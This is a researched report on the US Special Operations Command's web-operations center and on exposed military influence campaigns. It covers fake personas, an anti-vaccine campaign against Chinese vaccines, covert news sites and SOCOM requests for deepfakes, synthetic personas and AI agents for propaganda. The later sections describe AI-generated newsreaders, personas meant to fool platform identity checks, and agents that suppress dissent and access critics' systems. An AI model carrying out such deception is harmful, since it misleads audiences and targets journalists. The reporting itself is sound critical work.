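# The Joint MISO WebOps Center and AI-generated online influence operations by US Special Operations Command

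## What the center is and how it was set up

The Joint MISO WebOps Center (JMWC) is the US military center from which teams of service members, civilians and contractors try to influence foreign audiences over the internet. MISO stands for military information support operations, better known as psychological operations, which use messages meant to change what foreign audiences think and do. WebOps are MISO conducted through social media, websites and apps. US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) pays for the center. The command is based at MacDill Air Force Base in Florida and is responsible for US special operations forces.

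Most of the center's activity is classified. Most public information about its organisation comes from the Department of Defense's inspector general, its internal watchdog. According to the public summary of the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Special Operations Command's Joint Military Information Support Operations Web* (2023), the center dates from 2018 and provides facilities, technical support and "some additional capabilities" to teams from the combatant commands, the US military commands that are each responsible for a region or a function. Central Command (CENTCOM), for example, covers the Middle East.

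### Names and terms

Non-attributed online influence operations do not reveal that the US government is behind them, while some other operations carry the government's name, if only in small print. People who run non-attributed operations often use personas, which are invented people with online accounts.

Machine learning has added to the tools available for online influence operations. A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording made or altered with machine learning to pass for real. A language model is an AI system that writes and interprets text, and an AI agent is a language model set up to take a series of steps towards a goal with little human direction.

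In 2010 the Pentagon replaced the term "psychological operations" (PSYOP) with "military information support operations" (MISO). The Army thought the old term sounded threatening, according to Federal News Network's *Army Nixes Psy-Ops* (2010), and a SOCOM spokesman called the new one a more accurate label for leaflets, radio broadcasts and loudspeaker messages. The change caused confusion, and by 2017 Army units were taking back the PSYOP name, though the activity was still called MISO, according to Army Times' *The Army's psychological operations community is getting its name back* (2017).

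Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then reversed the 2010 decision altogether. He signed the Department of War's *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025) on 2 December, using the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The memorandum restored the term "PSYOP" with immediate effect and set a deadline of 30 September 2026, the end of the fiscal year, for completing the change. It defines the activity as conveying selected information to foreign audiences to influence the "emotions, motives, objective reasoning, and ultimately the behavior" of governments, groups and individuals. It also treats the two terms as interchangeable, so a 2026 document about PSYOP and a 2022 document about MISO concern the same activity.

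Hegseth's memorandum does not mention the center, which seems to have kept its name for at least some months afterwards. Peter Greany's *Deep Dive*, an undated public slide presentation on SOCOM's service contracts, still lists a "Joint MISO Web Center (JMWC)" among the headquarters offices it covers. The timelines for individual contracts on other slides begin in the third quarter of fiscal 2026 (April to June), so the presentation probably dates from around then, before Hegseth's deadline. SOCOM may have renamed the center since.

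### From news sites to a shared center

SOCOM was working on online influence ten years before the center existed. In 2008 it sought contractors for the Trans-Regional Web Initiative, which was to supply "web-based influence products and tools" anywhere in the world at short notice. General Dynamics Information Technology won the contract, and the project produced ten websites, according to The Intercept's *These Middle Eastern News Sites Are Actually U.S. Government Propaganda Operations*. The sites looked like independent newsrooms and served readers across the Middle East and South Asia. Local freelancers, whom the contract called "indigenous content stringers", wrote articles that combatant commands could use in the war on terror. Some articles were bland essays on coexistence between faiths. *Foreign Policy* reported in 2011 that others flattered Central Asian dictatorships.

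The sites disclosed their owner, which made them "overt" in military jargon. Roy Revie, a doctoral student at the University of Bath who analysed the network in 2015, still thought they were deceptive, because few readers open an "About" page to find out who pays for a news site. He also noticed that the English versions used the language code for British English, and concluded that SOCOM wanted to avoid appearing to address Americans. Congress judged the sites a failure and had cut off their funding by 2014, though some continued under CENTCOM.

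The inspector general's account of the center's founding does not mention these websites, but SOCOM sponsored both efforts, and both were meant to serve commands in different regions. Most combatant commands are responsible for one part of the world, while SOCOM works across all of them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Special Operations Forces (SOF)* (March 2019) noted that SOCOM had "recently" received the mission of fielding a transregional MISO capability. Under the web initiative, SOCOM hired a company to produce material for the commands to use, whereas at the center the commands' own teams do the work and SOCOM provides the shared resources.

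Three documents set up the center, and DoD Inspector General staff reviewed all of them for the *Management Advisory* (2022), a partly redacted report on the center's progress. The Deputy Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's second-ranking official, issued a memorandum on 23 February 2018. The "DoD Consolidated MISO WebOps Implementation Plan", which the Deputy Secretary had requested, followed on 2 March. Seven days is very little time to plan a center for several commands, so the drafting had probably begun before the memorandum. The word "consolidated" in the plan's title suggests that web teams already existed and that the task was to bring them together.

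Two and a half years later, on 20 August 2020, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council approved the third document, a "change request" for the center. The council consists of the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a senior officer from each of five military services, and it decides which gaps in the forces' abilities most need filling. Such a request covers everything a new capability needs around it, from doctrine and training to staff and buildings. This one contained 17 actions to take the center from "initial" to "full operational capability", the Pentagon's terms for when a unit has begun work and when it has all it needs. The council put SOCOM in charge but gave parts of the job to the services, the combatant commands and the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

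### Who sends the teams and who pays

A combatant command pays for the people on its own team, who work from the center's premises. The team runs internet-based MISO for the command's region and assesses online threats there. SOCOM pays for the "core", meaning the shared capabilities, the assessment of results and the management of the program. A CENTCOM team, for example, would address audiences in the Middle East and be paid by CENTCOM, but would use the facilities and technical support that SOCOM provides to every team.

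The public text does not list the participating commands. The inspector general did send the advisory to the heads of six regional ones: Africa, Central, European, Indo-Pacific, Northern and Southern Command. (Indo-Pacific Command has since gone back to its older name, Pacific Command, as Breaking Defense's *Goodbye INDOPACOM* reported.)

The implementation plan gives several reasons for this arrangement. It would save a good deal of money, presumably because six commands would no longer each buy the same tools. It would also provide a single framework for assessing and reporting results, which is needed to compare a campaign in Africa with one in Europe. Teams in one place would learn each other's techniques, and a single core could adopt new technology faster than several separate offices. These are sensible expectations, but the public version of the advisory contains no figures on savings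 and no test of whether the common assessment works. The center also depends on the commands and services for staff, and if they do not supply enough people it could be half empty, however well SOCOM builds the core.

A colonel or someone of similar rank appears to run the center. *Colonel Christopher Leung*, a speaker's page from the 2024 special operations convention SOF Week, names Leung as director at the time. He had previously commanded an information warfare task force for the Indo-Pacific and headed the branch that manages the careers of the Army's psychological operations officers. National Defense University's staff biography *Amy K. Sitze* (2021) places the center in J3, SOCOM's operations directorate. Greany lists it among the special staff at headquarters. The center may have moved, or the listing may only reflect how SOCOM groups its contracts.

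### Seventeen actions, nine unfinished

By late 2022 the center was well short of full capability. Of the 17 actions, five were ready to close, three were on schedule, and nine were outstanding. The DoD Inspector General explained what was delaying each of the nine.

| Outstanding action | What was holding it up |
|---|---|
| Put internet-based MISO into joint doctrine | The Joint Staff had to issue broader doctrine first |
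| Write a handbook on internet-based MISO | Too few core staff |
| An organisational change, partly redacted, that includes an alternate location | An unresolved policy barrier |
| Revise MISO training courses | Too few core staff |
| Catalogue lessons learned | Too few core staff |
| Add the subject to senior officers' education | The services had not yet responded |
| Fill the approved posts for combatant commands' teams | Posts still vacant |
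| Staff the core fully and complete a study of staffing needs | A new study was only starting |
| Put up a permanent building | No construction money yet |

For its first four years, the center ran web operations under the military's November 2014 manual for MISO, which predated the center. SOCOM had a new draft ready, but the year-long process of agreeing on it could not start until the Joint Staff published a more general manual on information in joint operations, which it did on 14 September 2022.

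Staffing was the larger difficulty. Center personnel told the inspector general that people with the right skills are hard to find and need long training before they are useful. The evaluators also found problems that the staff shortage does not explain. Two years after the council approved the plan, some of the offices meant to carry it out had not heard of it. When the evaluators wrote to the offices that shared responsibility for the 17 actions, the National Defense University did not know it was one of them. The Air Land Sea Application Center, which was supposed to help write the handbook, had not been tracking the task and asked for a copy of the change request. Officials under the Assistant Secretary of Defense for special operations were unsure why they were on the list. The inspector general faulted the center's core for not coordinating with the offices regularly. The core was given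 until August 2023 to finish the handbook and the lessons learned, and until February 2024 to finish the training courses.

The building is the only action that can be traced in later records, because construction budgets are public. Under the change request, it would be funded in fiscal 2023 and occupied in 2025 or 2026. By the time of the advisory, SOCOM had an approved site and an environmental study under way, but the Department of Defense construction plan for fiscal 2023 to 2027 scheduled a "SOF Joint MISO Web-Operations Facility" at MacDill for fiscal 2027, at $76.6 million. Two years later, the department's plan listed the same building at $84 million. SOCOM's *FY 2025 Military Construction Project Data* (2024) and *FY 2026 Military Construction Project Data* (2025) contain no request for a project at MacDill. The Department of War plan for fiscal 2027 to 2031 no longer lists the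 web-operations building, and SOCOM's only entry for the base is a $50 million "HQ SOCOM Operations Complex". The center may be included in that complex, or its building may have been dropped.

In the meantime, the center probably works from temporary quarters. According to SamSearch's *Notice of Intent to Extend Contract for Lease of Modular Facility* (2025), a contract database's copy of a federal notice dated 11 December, the department intended to extend its lease on a modular building at MacDill called "Military Information Support Operations (MISO) II". The notice does not name the center, but the building is probably the center's because the change request called for temporary facilities and the contract number points to a lease from fiscal 2020.

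None of these documents gives the center's annual budget. Greany's slides list contracts for MISO support to J39, another SOCOM office, including one for $23.5 million that runs from 2021 to 2026, but they don't link that money to the center. It is also unclear whether the center has reached full capability. In June 2023, the DoD Inspector General was still recommending a funding mechanism for its core.

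### The case for more money

To show the possible consequences of delay, the inspector general compared US spending with that of other countries, citing a March 2022 CENTCOM briefing. The briefing put annual spending on "MISO/global influence" at roughly $10 billion for China, $1.35 billion for Iran, $1.3 billion for Russia and $880 million for the United States. By these figures, China spends more than eleven times as much as the United States, and Iran and Russia each spend about 50 percent more.

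The estimates are rough. According to a footnote in the advisory, they come from public sources, leave out covert spending and make no allowance for lower operating costs in China, Russia and Iran. The lower costs strengthen CENTCOM's case, because if a writer or video editor is cheaper in Tehran than in Tampa, a dollar buys more influence work in Tehran and the real gap is wider than the table suggests. Leaving out covert spending could skew the comparison in either direction, since all four governments have hidden programs and outsiders don't know how much they spend. The omission is especially relevant to this center because the footnote doesn't make clear whether non-attributed military operations count as covert. If they do, the American figure excludes much of the activity that the comparison was supposed to support.

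A bigger problem is that the category "MISO/global influence" combines a military activity with something that could include state broadcasters, cultural institutes and foreign aid, and the advisory does not specify which budgets CENTCOM's staff counted. A total for a whole government's foreign messaging would be a poor guide to what SOCOM's web teams need. CENTCOM also conducts online influence operations itself, so it was not a disinterested source. Based on these numbers, China probably spends far more than the United States on influencing foreigners in ways that outsiders can see, but the numbers don't show whether the center needed a $77 million building or more handbook writers.

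American commanders have continued to argue that the country is behind. In 2025 General Bryan Fenton, then head of SOCOM, told lawmakers that the national security apparatus as a whole deserved an "F" for its information operations, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth issues directive to bring back ‘psyop’ terminology* (2025).

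## How the US military's online campaigns have worked

Since 2022, researchers, reporters and social media companies have exposed four sets of online influence campaigns by the US military. None of them named the center as the operator. Their evidence points to CENTCOM, two regional special operations headquarters, and General Dynamics Information Technology (GDIT), the contractor that produced SOCOM's earlier news sites. Reuters came closest to naming the center when it described a propaganda facility at MacDill Air Force Base.

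### Fake personas in the Middle East and Central Asia

In July and August 2022, Twitter (now X) and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, removed two overlapping sets of accounts for deceptive behaviour and gave part of the data to outside researchers. Graphika, a company that maps online communities, and the Stanford Internet Observatory, then a research group at Stanford University, published a joint study, *Unheard Voice* (2022). It covers almost 300,000 tweets from 146 Twitter accounts, along with 39 Facebook profiles, 16 Facebook pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts. The researchers set aside the Twitter accounts that belonged to SOCOM's old overt news network and analysed the covert ones. The people running the covert accounts had spent almost five years promoting American interests and attacking Russia, China and Iran. Their audiences were in Central Asia, Iran, Afghanistan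 and the Arabic-speaking Middle East.

The operators set up ten sham news outlets for Central Asia, with names such as Intergazeta and Vostochnaya Pravda. They filled Intergazeta with articles from the BBC's Russian service and from Meduza, an independent Russian news site, often with small changes to make them look original. They also translated English texts so literally that the Russian sounded foreign, and posted translated press releases from US embassies. Personas who claimed to live in Europe or Central Asia posed as the outlets' administrators and shared the articles in local discussion groups. Iranian personas posted poetry, content about food and a picture of cats along with their political content. One Afghan persona spread an unverified story that Iran was sending home the bodies of dead refugees with organs missing, and linked to a video on a site that named CENTCOM as its sponsor.

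The researchers identified AI only in the profile photographs. Some came from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce realistic images by competing with a second that is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Faces made this way could be recognized because the eyes sat at the same point in every picture. When the researchers laid one persona's portrait over two generated faces from elsewhere, the eyes lined up. Other portraits were collages, including one of a man in a suit whose torso came from a 2012 fashion blog.

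The operators were careless about timing. In several groups, accounts almost always posted in the first second of a minute, often at intervals of 15 or 30 minutes, which suggests they used scheduling software. According to Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022), the operators also posted mainly during American business hours, when much of their audience would have been at home or asleep.

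Very few people responded. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets. Only 19 percent of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers, and the two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data openly declared a link to the US military. On Facebook, about 22,000 accounts followed at least one of the pages, and the operators spent about $2,500 on advertising. But two of their videos drew hundreds of thousands of views. One was about Kyrgyzstan's reported ban on Russian war symbols, and the other, which had no political content, showed an Uzbek farmer growing apricots and watermelons in the desert. Likes and retweets don't count people who read without reacting, but with so few followers there can't have been many.

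### How far the trail leads to CENTCOM

Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory did not name an operator, but they found a strong clue in an Arabic-language Twitter account called "Discoverer", which had a generated face and claimed to serve "Iraqis and Arabs". In archived copies from before May 2021, its profile listed its location as Florida and described the account as belonging to CENTCOM. Meta later linked the whole network to "individuals associated with the US military", without saying which command they worked for.

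Lee Fang, a reporter, found better evidence in Twitter's own files. *How Twitter Aided the Pentagon's Covert Online Propaganda Campaign*, first published by The Intercept in December 2022, describes an email of 26 July 2017 from Nathaniel Kahler, then an official working with CENTCOM. Kahler sent Twitter a list of 52 Arabic-language accounts that the command used "to amplify certain messages" and asked the company to exempt them from its filters. Some were not showing up under hashtags, perhaps because Twitter's software had flagged them as bots. A former Twitter employee said the accounts often engaged with extremist groups and so looked like spam. Twitter staff applied a "whitelist" tag the same day, which gave the accounts most of the benefits of verification without the visible blue check.

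Kahler had told Twitter that the accounts would acknowledge their link to the US government. Several accounts then deleted the acknowledgement and posed as ordinary users. The Discoverer account was on Kahler's list, which ties at least one of the fake personas directly to CENTCOM. The evidence of a link to SOCOM is much weaker, since Kahler only offered to supply further paperwork from his own office or from SOCOM.

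Twitter's executives knew by 2020 that the military was running undisclosed accounts, yet many of the accounts stayed online until a mass suspension in May 2022. Fang had access to the files for three days, and an attorney ran the searches for him, so other emails may show more of what the company knew.

It remains unclear whether the people who ran the personas also ran the openly sponsored websites that the personas promoted. In *U.S. Influence Operations*, Stanford researchers DiResta and Perrino (2022) found that SOCOM's old news sites had come back under new names in 2016 and 2017, with CENTCOM as the declared sponsor, and that the covert accounts appeared at nearly the same time. They found no evidence that the same people were behind both. They also thought the personas were not worth the risk, because the military had endangered the credibility of truthful American messages to reach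 almost no audience.

### The campaign against China's vaccines

Some of the same accounts had taken part in a campaign with more serious potential consequences. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) describes how the US military used fake accounts to discredit Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines from spring 2020 to mid-2021. A senior defense official confirmed to Reuters that the military had secretly disparaged China's vaccine in the developing world, but gave no details.

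The campaign began in the Philippines. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X that matched former officials' descriptions, nearly all created in the summer of 2020 and posing as Filipinos. They posted under a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". CENTCOM officers then started their own version aimed at Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East. It used the disputed claim that China's vaccines contained pork gelatin and so broke Islamic law. Sinovac, the Chinese manufacturer, said its vaccine contained nothing from pigs, and many religious authorities would have permitted it even if it had. One image showed a pig made of syringes. Reuters does not mention AI in its account of how the military made this material.

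Jonathan Braga, the general who led Special Operations Command Pacific, had pressed for the Philippine campaign. SOCOM trains and equips regional special operations headquarters like his, but each region's combatant commander directs their operations. Psychological operations soldiers and contractors posted online for the campaign from "trailers and squat buildings" at MacDill, in what Reuters calls the military's psychological operations center in Tampa, Florida.

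That was probably the JMWC. The center, which houses several commands' web teams, was already two years old, and the leased modular building at MacDill would fit Reuters' description. But Reuters does not name the center, and CENTCOM also has its headquarters on the base, so a separate office could have done the work.

X's investigators used internet addresses and browser data to trace more than 150 fake accounts to CENTCOM and its contractors in Tampa. A later Pentagon audit faulted the main contractor, GDIT, for doing too little to hide where the accounts came from. In February 2024 GDIT won a $493 million contract that Reuters describes as continuing its clandestine influence work for the military. The South China Morning Post's *US military sowed disinformation to undermine trust in Chinese vaccines*, an opinion column, identifies the customer as SOCOM but describes the work as "technical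 and mission support services", which could include much besides propaganda.

Facebook's staff easily spotted the accounts and warned the Pentagon about them in the summer of 2020. The Pentagon promised to stop spreading Covid propaganda but did not. In the spring of 2021 the Biden White House ordered an end to all anti-vaccine messages, but some posts continued for weeks. An officer involved in the program told Reuters, "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud," and added that nobody had considered public health.

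Together the fake accounts had tens of thousands of followers. Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts, or whether anyone died after refusing a vaccine because of them. By June 2021 the Philippines had fully vaccinated only 2.1 million of its 114 million people, but the few hundred fake accounts probably contributed little to that. China's vaccine had reached the country only in March, and richer countries had bought most of the world's supply. Many Filipinos already distrusted China, and many had distrusted vaccines since a scare over a dengue vaccine introduced in 2016.

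Still, a small effect could have led to deaths, because Sinovac's vaccine was the main one available in the Philippines for about a year. People who lose faith in one vaccine also tend to doubt others, so the campaign could have made people less willing to take American vaccines when they arrived.

### Seven news sites with bought audiences

After the Pentagon reviewed its online operations in 2022, the contractors changed their methods. In April 2026 Sam Biddle of The Intercept identified two news sites, Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News, that had begun publishing in 2023. According to their "About" pages, they belong to a media organisation "publicly funded from the budget of the United States Government". The notice doesn't mention the military. Older CENTCOM sites had named the command until the Stanford study appeared, after which those still running switched to the same vague wording. The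 two newer outlets did not disclose any link to the US government on Instagram.

AI was now producing some of the content. In January 2026 a newsreader presented the regional headlines in Arabic on Al-Fassel's YouTube channel. Sejin Paik, who studies deepfakes at Georgetown University, thought the newsreader was AI-generated, mainly because he almost never blinked. A researcher at the human rights organisation Witness agreed and pointed to oddities in the newsreader's skin, hands and teeth. Another Al-Fassel video used an AI-generated picture of a futuristic city to illustrate the Trump administration's plans for Gaza.

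Biddle asked Renée DiResta, a co-author of the Stanford study, for comment, and she looked for related sites. In *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, DiResta (2026) identifies seven sites that share code and have numbered tags in their web addresses. The numbering has two gaps, so there may be two more sites.

| Site | Languages | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Fassel | Arabic, English | Iran, the Houthis, Hamas and Gaza |
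| Pishtaz News | Farsi, English | Iran's military, economy and repression |
| Entorno Diario (now closed) | Spanish, English, Portuguese | China in Latin America |
| Kontur Novosti | Russian | Criticism of the Kremlin, support for Ukraine |
| GlobalWatch | Several, including Ukrainian, Tagalog and Korean | Security and defence |
| BlueShift News | English | Space |
| Focus News | Several | Security, economics and China in the Indo-Pacific |

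GDIT was paying Google to advertise all seven sites, as well as CENTCOM Citadel, which openly declares Pentagon sponsorship. Four of the seven also shared tracking code with an older site that had named CENTCOM as its sponsor. This is good evidence that GDIT promotes the sites, but as DiResta points out, it doesn't show who orders or approves the articles.

Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News probably work for CENTCOM. Their articles often repeat its press releases, and Pishtaz News follows only CENTCOM's Farsi account on Instagram. But Latin America, Ukraine and the Pacific are outside CENTCOM's region, so GDIT seems to be serving several commands at once. No public evidence connects the seven sites to the center.

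#### Entorno Diario

GDIT seems to have bought the sites' audience. DiResta found no large network of personas spreading their articles, but posts from the sites' main accounts on X drew more than 67 million views. More than 56 million of those went to 227 Spanish posts by Entorno Diario, an average of nearly 250,000 each. The outlet's English account published similar material, but its 135 posts drew only 2,426 views, about 18 each.

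The difference is far too large for language to explain. Small accounts would suddenly reach hundreds of thousands of people with one post, then go back to reaching almost nobody. X has no full public archive of advertising, so DiResta had to infer that someone had paid to promote the Spanish posts. Google's records and Meta's archive confirm paid promotion on other platforms. Al-Fassel's advertisements on Meta targeted Lebanon, Yemen and Egypt, and Kontur Novosti's targeted Ukrainian regions including Kharkiv and Odesa.

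These figures are hard to compare with those for the older personas. A view means only that a post appeared on a screen, perhaps for a moment as someone scrolled past. Al-Fassel had only about 2,400 followers on X, and Pishtaz News had 132. The military could now put an article in front of millions of people, which the personas never did, but there is no measurement of whether this changed anyone's mind.

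Entorno Diario's articles were mostly true. DiResta recovered 553 of them, published between July 2023 and September 2025. Using manual checks and two language models, she fact-checked 42 that the outlet had promoted on X and found one serious factual error, which confused Colombia's Gulf Clan with Mexico's Gulf Cartel. The outlet's bias was in the subjects it chose and in what its writers implied. About 70 percent of the recovered articles mentioned China, and none seemed to present its activity in Latin America favourably. One article linked a woman's murder in Bogotá to a Chinese company's late delivery of a hospital, because the ambulance had to take her to one further away. The murder and the delay were both real, but the article gave no evidence that she would have survived if the hospital had been delivered on time.

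The other sites may be less reliable. Biddle found an Al-Fassel article that called the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, "crippled" and able to offer Iran only verbal support. The Houthis fired cruise missiles at Israel the next day.

About a third of Entorno Diario's articles came from the news agency Agence France-Presse, and just over half carried a named writer's byline. DiResta could not verify 31 of 55 bylines across the seven sites. One appeared to be a Chinese rendering of the name of Garfield, the cartoon cat. Some writers may have used pseudonyms for safety reasons.

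Readers noticed something was wrong but rarely worked out what it was. One asked who was paying to promote an Entorno Diario post. Others asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, about its claims about 31 times. Grok assessed the individual claims, but in the replies DiResta reviewed, it never identified the US government as the funder. Only one user across the network did. Fact-checking is a weak defence against this kind of propaganda because a reader can confirm every statement in an article and still not learn who chose the subject or paid to promote the article.

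### La Tilde

In June 2026, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Is Running an AI Propaganda Mill Targeting Latin America* described La Tilde, a Spanish and English site that depends much more heavily on AI. Development began early that year. The site mixes personal finance advice with praise for US military operations, including the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Its "About" page carries the same funding notice as Al-Fassel's.

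An AI-text detector, Pangram, flagged several articles as partly or wholly machine-written. Such detectors sometimes flag human writing by mistake, but there is stronger evidence that the site used AI-generated pictures. Image files on the site came from Midjourney, an AI image generator, and file names often included part of the prompt. One picture showed the White House with several columns missing. Some file names also included the name Antpack, a Colombian marketing firm that designed the site as a subcontractor. The site used real photographs from a Pentagon library for articles about the US military.

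Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon cyber policy adviser now at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, called the content lazy but said AI could let the military set up a new outlet or change its target much faster. La Tilde's web addresses already show sections for seven countries, including Jamaica and Peru. The Intercept gives no audience figures for the site, which was still unfinished.

A defense official told The Intercept that La Tilde is a messaging platform for Special Operations Command South, the special operations headquarters for Latin America and the Caribbean. The headquarters' spokesperson would only repeat the site's funding notice. Southern Command, the combatant command for the same region, said it "does not fund, operate, or have any official association with La Tilde".

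Both statements about who runs the site could be true if SOCOM funds it. But Southern Command directs the operations of Special Operations Command South, so its denial of "any official association" is hard to reconcile with the official's account, unless it was speaking only for its own headquarters. The official's anonymity makes the claim harder to check, though the spokesperson did not deny it. If the official is right, La Tilde has a closer connection to special operations forces than any of the seven sites DiResta mapped. The Intercept found no evidence that the center runs La Tilde.

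## The AI tools SOCOM has asked industry to build

In the campaigns that outsiders have examined, the military and its contractors used AI mainly for profile pictures, illustrations, a newsreader and some articles. SOCOM and one of its subordinate commands have asked industry for much more. The Intercept reported on three requests, in 2023, 2024 and 2025, which cover fake video, invented people convincing enough to fool a social media platform, and AI agents that argue with strangers online. All three come from wish lists, which are public documents naming technologies that the military would like companies to propose. These lists don't show that anyone bought or used the technologies.

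Two of the lists are editions of the same document, SOCOM's *BAA for Advancement of Technologies for Use by Special Operations Forces* (2020). BAA stands for "broad agency announcement", an open call for research proposals. SOCOM's Directorate of Science and Technology issues it, and companies, universities and laboratories respond with short papers on what they could deliver within five to seven years. The directorate revises the list each year after asking SOCOM's component commands and procurement offices what they need, according to a 2025 SOCOM presentation. An entry therefore suggests that someone in special operations wanted the tool, but it's rarely possible to tell who.

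### Deepfakes and household devices

SOCOM added a section on MISO to its list in October 2022, as The Intercept's *U.S. Special Forces Want to Use Deepfakes for Psy-Ops* reported the following March. The Intercept published the next edition of the list, *U.S. SOCOM Procurement Document Announcing Desire to Utilize Deepfakes* (2023), dated 15 February 2023. SOCOM's change log for that edition lists only a new closing date and new submission instructions, so the MISO section is almost certainly unchanged since October.

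The passage is one sentence and three bullet points long. SOCOM wanted technology for "influence operations, digital deception, communication disruption, and disinformation campaigns". American officials usually use "disinformation" to describe what other governments do.

One tool would take in social media posts and local news to help MISO staff plan campaigns and write messages. Another would use deepfakes "or other similar technology" to produce messages and spread them through "non-traditional channels". SOCOM did not specify who would appear in the fake videos or what the channels were.

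The most intrusive request concerned the Internet of Things, everyday objects connected to the internet, such as cameras and speakers. SOCOM wanted to "takeover" these devices, collect data from "local populaces" and analyze it to learn which messages people would accept. The Intercept interpreted this as eavesdropping on the audience. The request does not specify the kind of data, but the devices would belong to ordinary residents, whether or not anyone suspected them of wrongdoing.

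SOCOM wanted all three tools for "peer/near peer environments", meaning rivalry with powers such as China and Russia. It did not restrict them to wartime. Elsewhere in the document, SOCOM describes its forces as working across "campaigning, crisis, and conflict", and campaigning includes peacetime work.

### Invented people

The second request came from Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), the part of SOCOM that carries out its most secret missions. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Wants to Use AI to Create Deepfake Internet Users* (2024) reports that JSOC's 76-page list included a request for software that could generate "convincing online personas". Each would look like a unique human being who "does not exist in the real world".

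JSOC wanted photographs of every persona with several facial expressions, including pictures good enough for a government identity document. It also wanted video, sound and matching backgrounds, so that the persona could appear in a selfie video that social media algorithms would not detect as fake. It named StyleGAN, a face generator that the chip company Nvidia released in 2019, as an example of the technology it wanted. A face that moves, speaks and changes expression would be much harder to recognize as fake than the still portraits of CENTCOM's old personas.

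The stated purpose was to "gather information from public online forums", which would make this a tool for intelligence rather than propaganda. But nobody needs a picture of a face or a selfie video to read a public forum. The Intercept suggested a more plausible reason, which is that many government services now make applicants film themselves to prove they are real, and JSOC may have wanted to get past such checks. Some forums also admit only people whom existing members trust. Once a persona has an account, no technical barrier stops its operator from posting as well as reading.

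JSOC's list is even weaker evidence of a purchase than SOCOM's. JSOC prepared a secret version and a shorter unclassified version of an earlier edition, the *2023 Technology Interest Items List* (2023), and told companies in its notice that this was not a solicitation. The list that The Intercept saw in October 2024 is probably the unclassified one mentioned in SOCOM's *2024 Joint Capability and Technology Engagement (JCTE)* (2024), an invitation to industry. SOCOM published that list in September to influence what companies developed with their own money. It offered them cooperative research agreements, which let a government body share staff and facilities with a company but not pay it.

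### Agents that join the argument

SOCOM's third and most far-reaching request was for AI agents, or several language models with specialised roles, "to increase the scale of influence operations". The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* quoted it in August 2025 from a section of SOCOM's list headed "Advanced Technology Augmentations to Military Information Support Operations".

The system would scrape and analyse online discussion, then reply with messages that served MISO objectives and "suppress dissenting arguments". It would also write "source material" for its own side to cite. This function resembles the sham news outlets of CENTCOM's Central Asian campaign, but under the 2025 request software would write both the article and the comment that links to it.

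SOCOM did not explain what it meant by "suppress". The word appears among functions that all involve writing, so it probably means outnumbering or out-arguing opponents rather than getting their posts removed. That would still make it harder for people in another country to find each other's real opinions.

SOCOM also wants the program to "access profiles, networks, and systems" of people who try to counter or discredit the military's messages, and to use what it learns to write a message aimed at that person or group. Access to a profile could mean reading a public page, but access to someone's "systems" sounds like hacking. These critics include the journalists and researchers who expose such messages, many of whom were Americans in the cases known so far. SOCOM's spokesman, Dan Lessard, told The Intercept that the command's operations do not target the American public, but the passages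 the outlet quoted contain no exception for American critics.

The last function is to rehearse campaigns. AI agents with assigned skills, personalities and cultural backgrounds would act as a planning team and test campaigns on simulated individuals and groups, and eventually on "comprehensive models of entire societies". A planner could compare several versions of a message before showing any of them to real people.

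SOCOM asked for these tools because online discussion moves too fast for service members to keep up. The center's staff shortage may have been another reason, since software that writes replies could partly make up for unfilled jobs. However, no public document links the request to the center.

### No known purchase

The 2025 wording probably comes from the seventh amendment to SOCOM's list, which took effect on 1 August that year. The same week, DefenseScoop's *SOCOM adds new advanced AI capabilities to tech wish list* described a different part of the amendment, on AI agents for drones and other unmanned systems. Lessard acknowledged that SOCOM was pursuing "cutting-edge, AI-enabled capabilities" and said humans would oversee them, but he did not name a product.

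No contract, test or use of any tool in the three requests has become public. No 2026 list with an influence section has become public either, although a newer list probably exists because SOCOM revises it every year. Secret versions and classified contracts could hide much of this work, so the lack of a public award is weak evidence that SOCOM bought nothing.

SOCOM (2025) asked industry about "agentic" AI again on 15 December, with answers due in January 2026, but its public notice doesn't mention influence. DefenseScoop's *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the startup announced an agreement with SOCOM worth up to $7.5 million. Its software is for planning military campaigns in general, turning a commander's objectives into linked tactics and tasks and revising the plan as a fight changes. The company did not describe it as a tool for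 propaganda.

In November 2022 another Pentagon office, the Irregular Warfare Technical Support Directorate (IWTSD), paid for work closer to the wish lists. It awarded $578,620 to Moonshot CVE, a company in Washington, for a prototype that identifies groups at risk of radicalisation or of hostile influence campaigns online and helps check counter-messages. The Pentagon therefore does buy software for choosing audiences and refining messages, but deepfakes and autonomous agents are a much bigger step.

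### Hypocrisy and trust

The US government spent years warning about the technology SOCOM was asking for. In September 2023 the FBI and two other federal agencies called deepfakes a growing challenge, and in 2024 intelligence officials described AI-generated content as an accelerant for Russian, Chinese and Iranian influence campaigns. Chris Meserole, then head of the Brookings Institution's AI initiative, told The Intercept in 2023 that the Pentagon "should not be fighting fire with fire". He argued that deepfakes make people doubt real recordings as well as fake ones, and that democracies depend on some shared idea of what is true.

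In The Intercept, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, made a related objection to JSOC's personas. She argued that the technology had no legitimate use except deception and that American use would embolden other governments. Daniel Byman, a security scholar at Georgetown University, was more concerned about the effect at home. Some parts of the government have the job of deceiving people, and he worried that Americans who learn about that work may stop believing the parts that need public trust.

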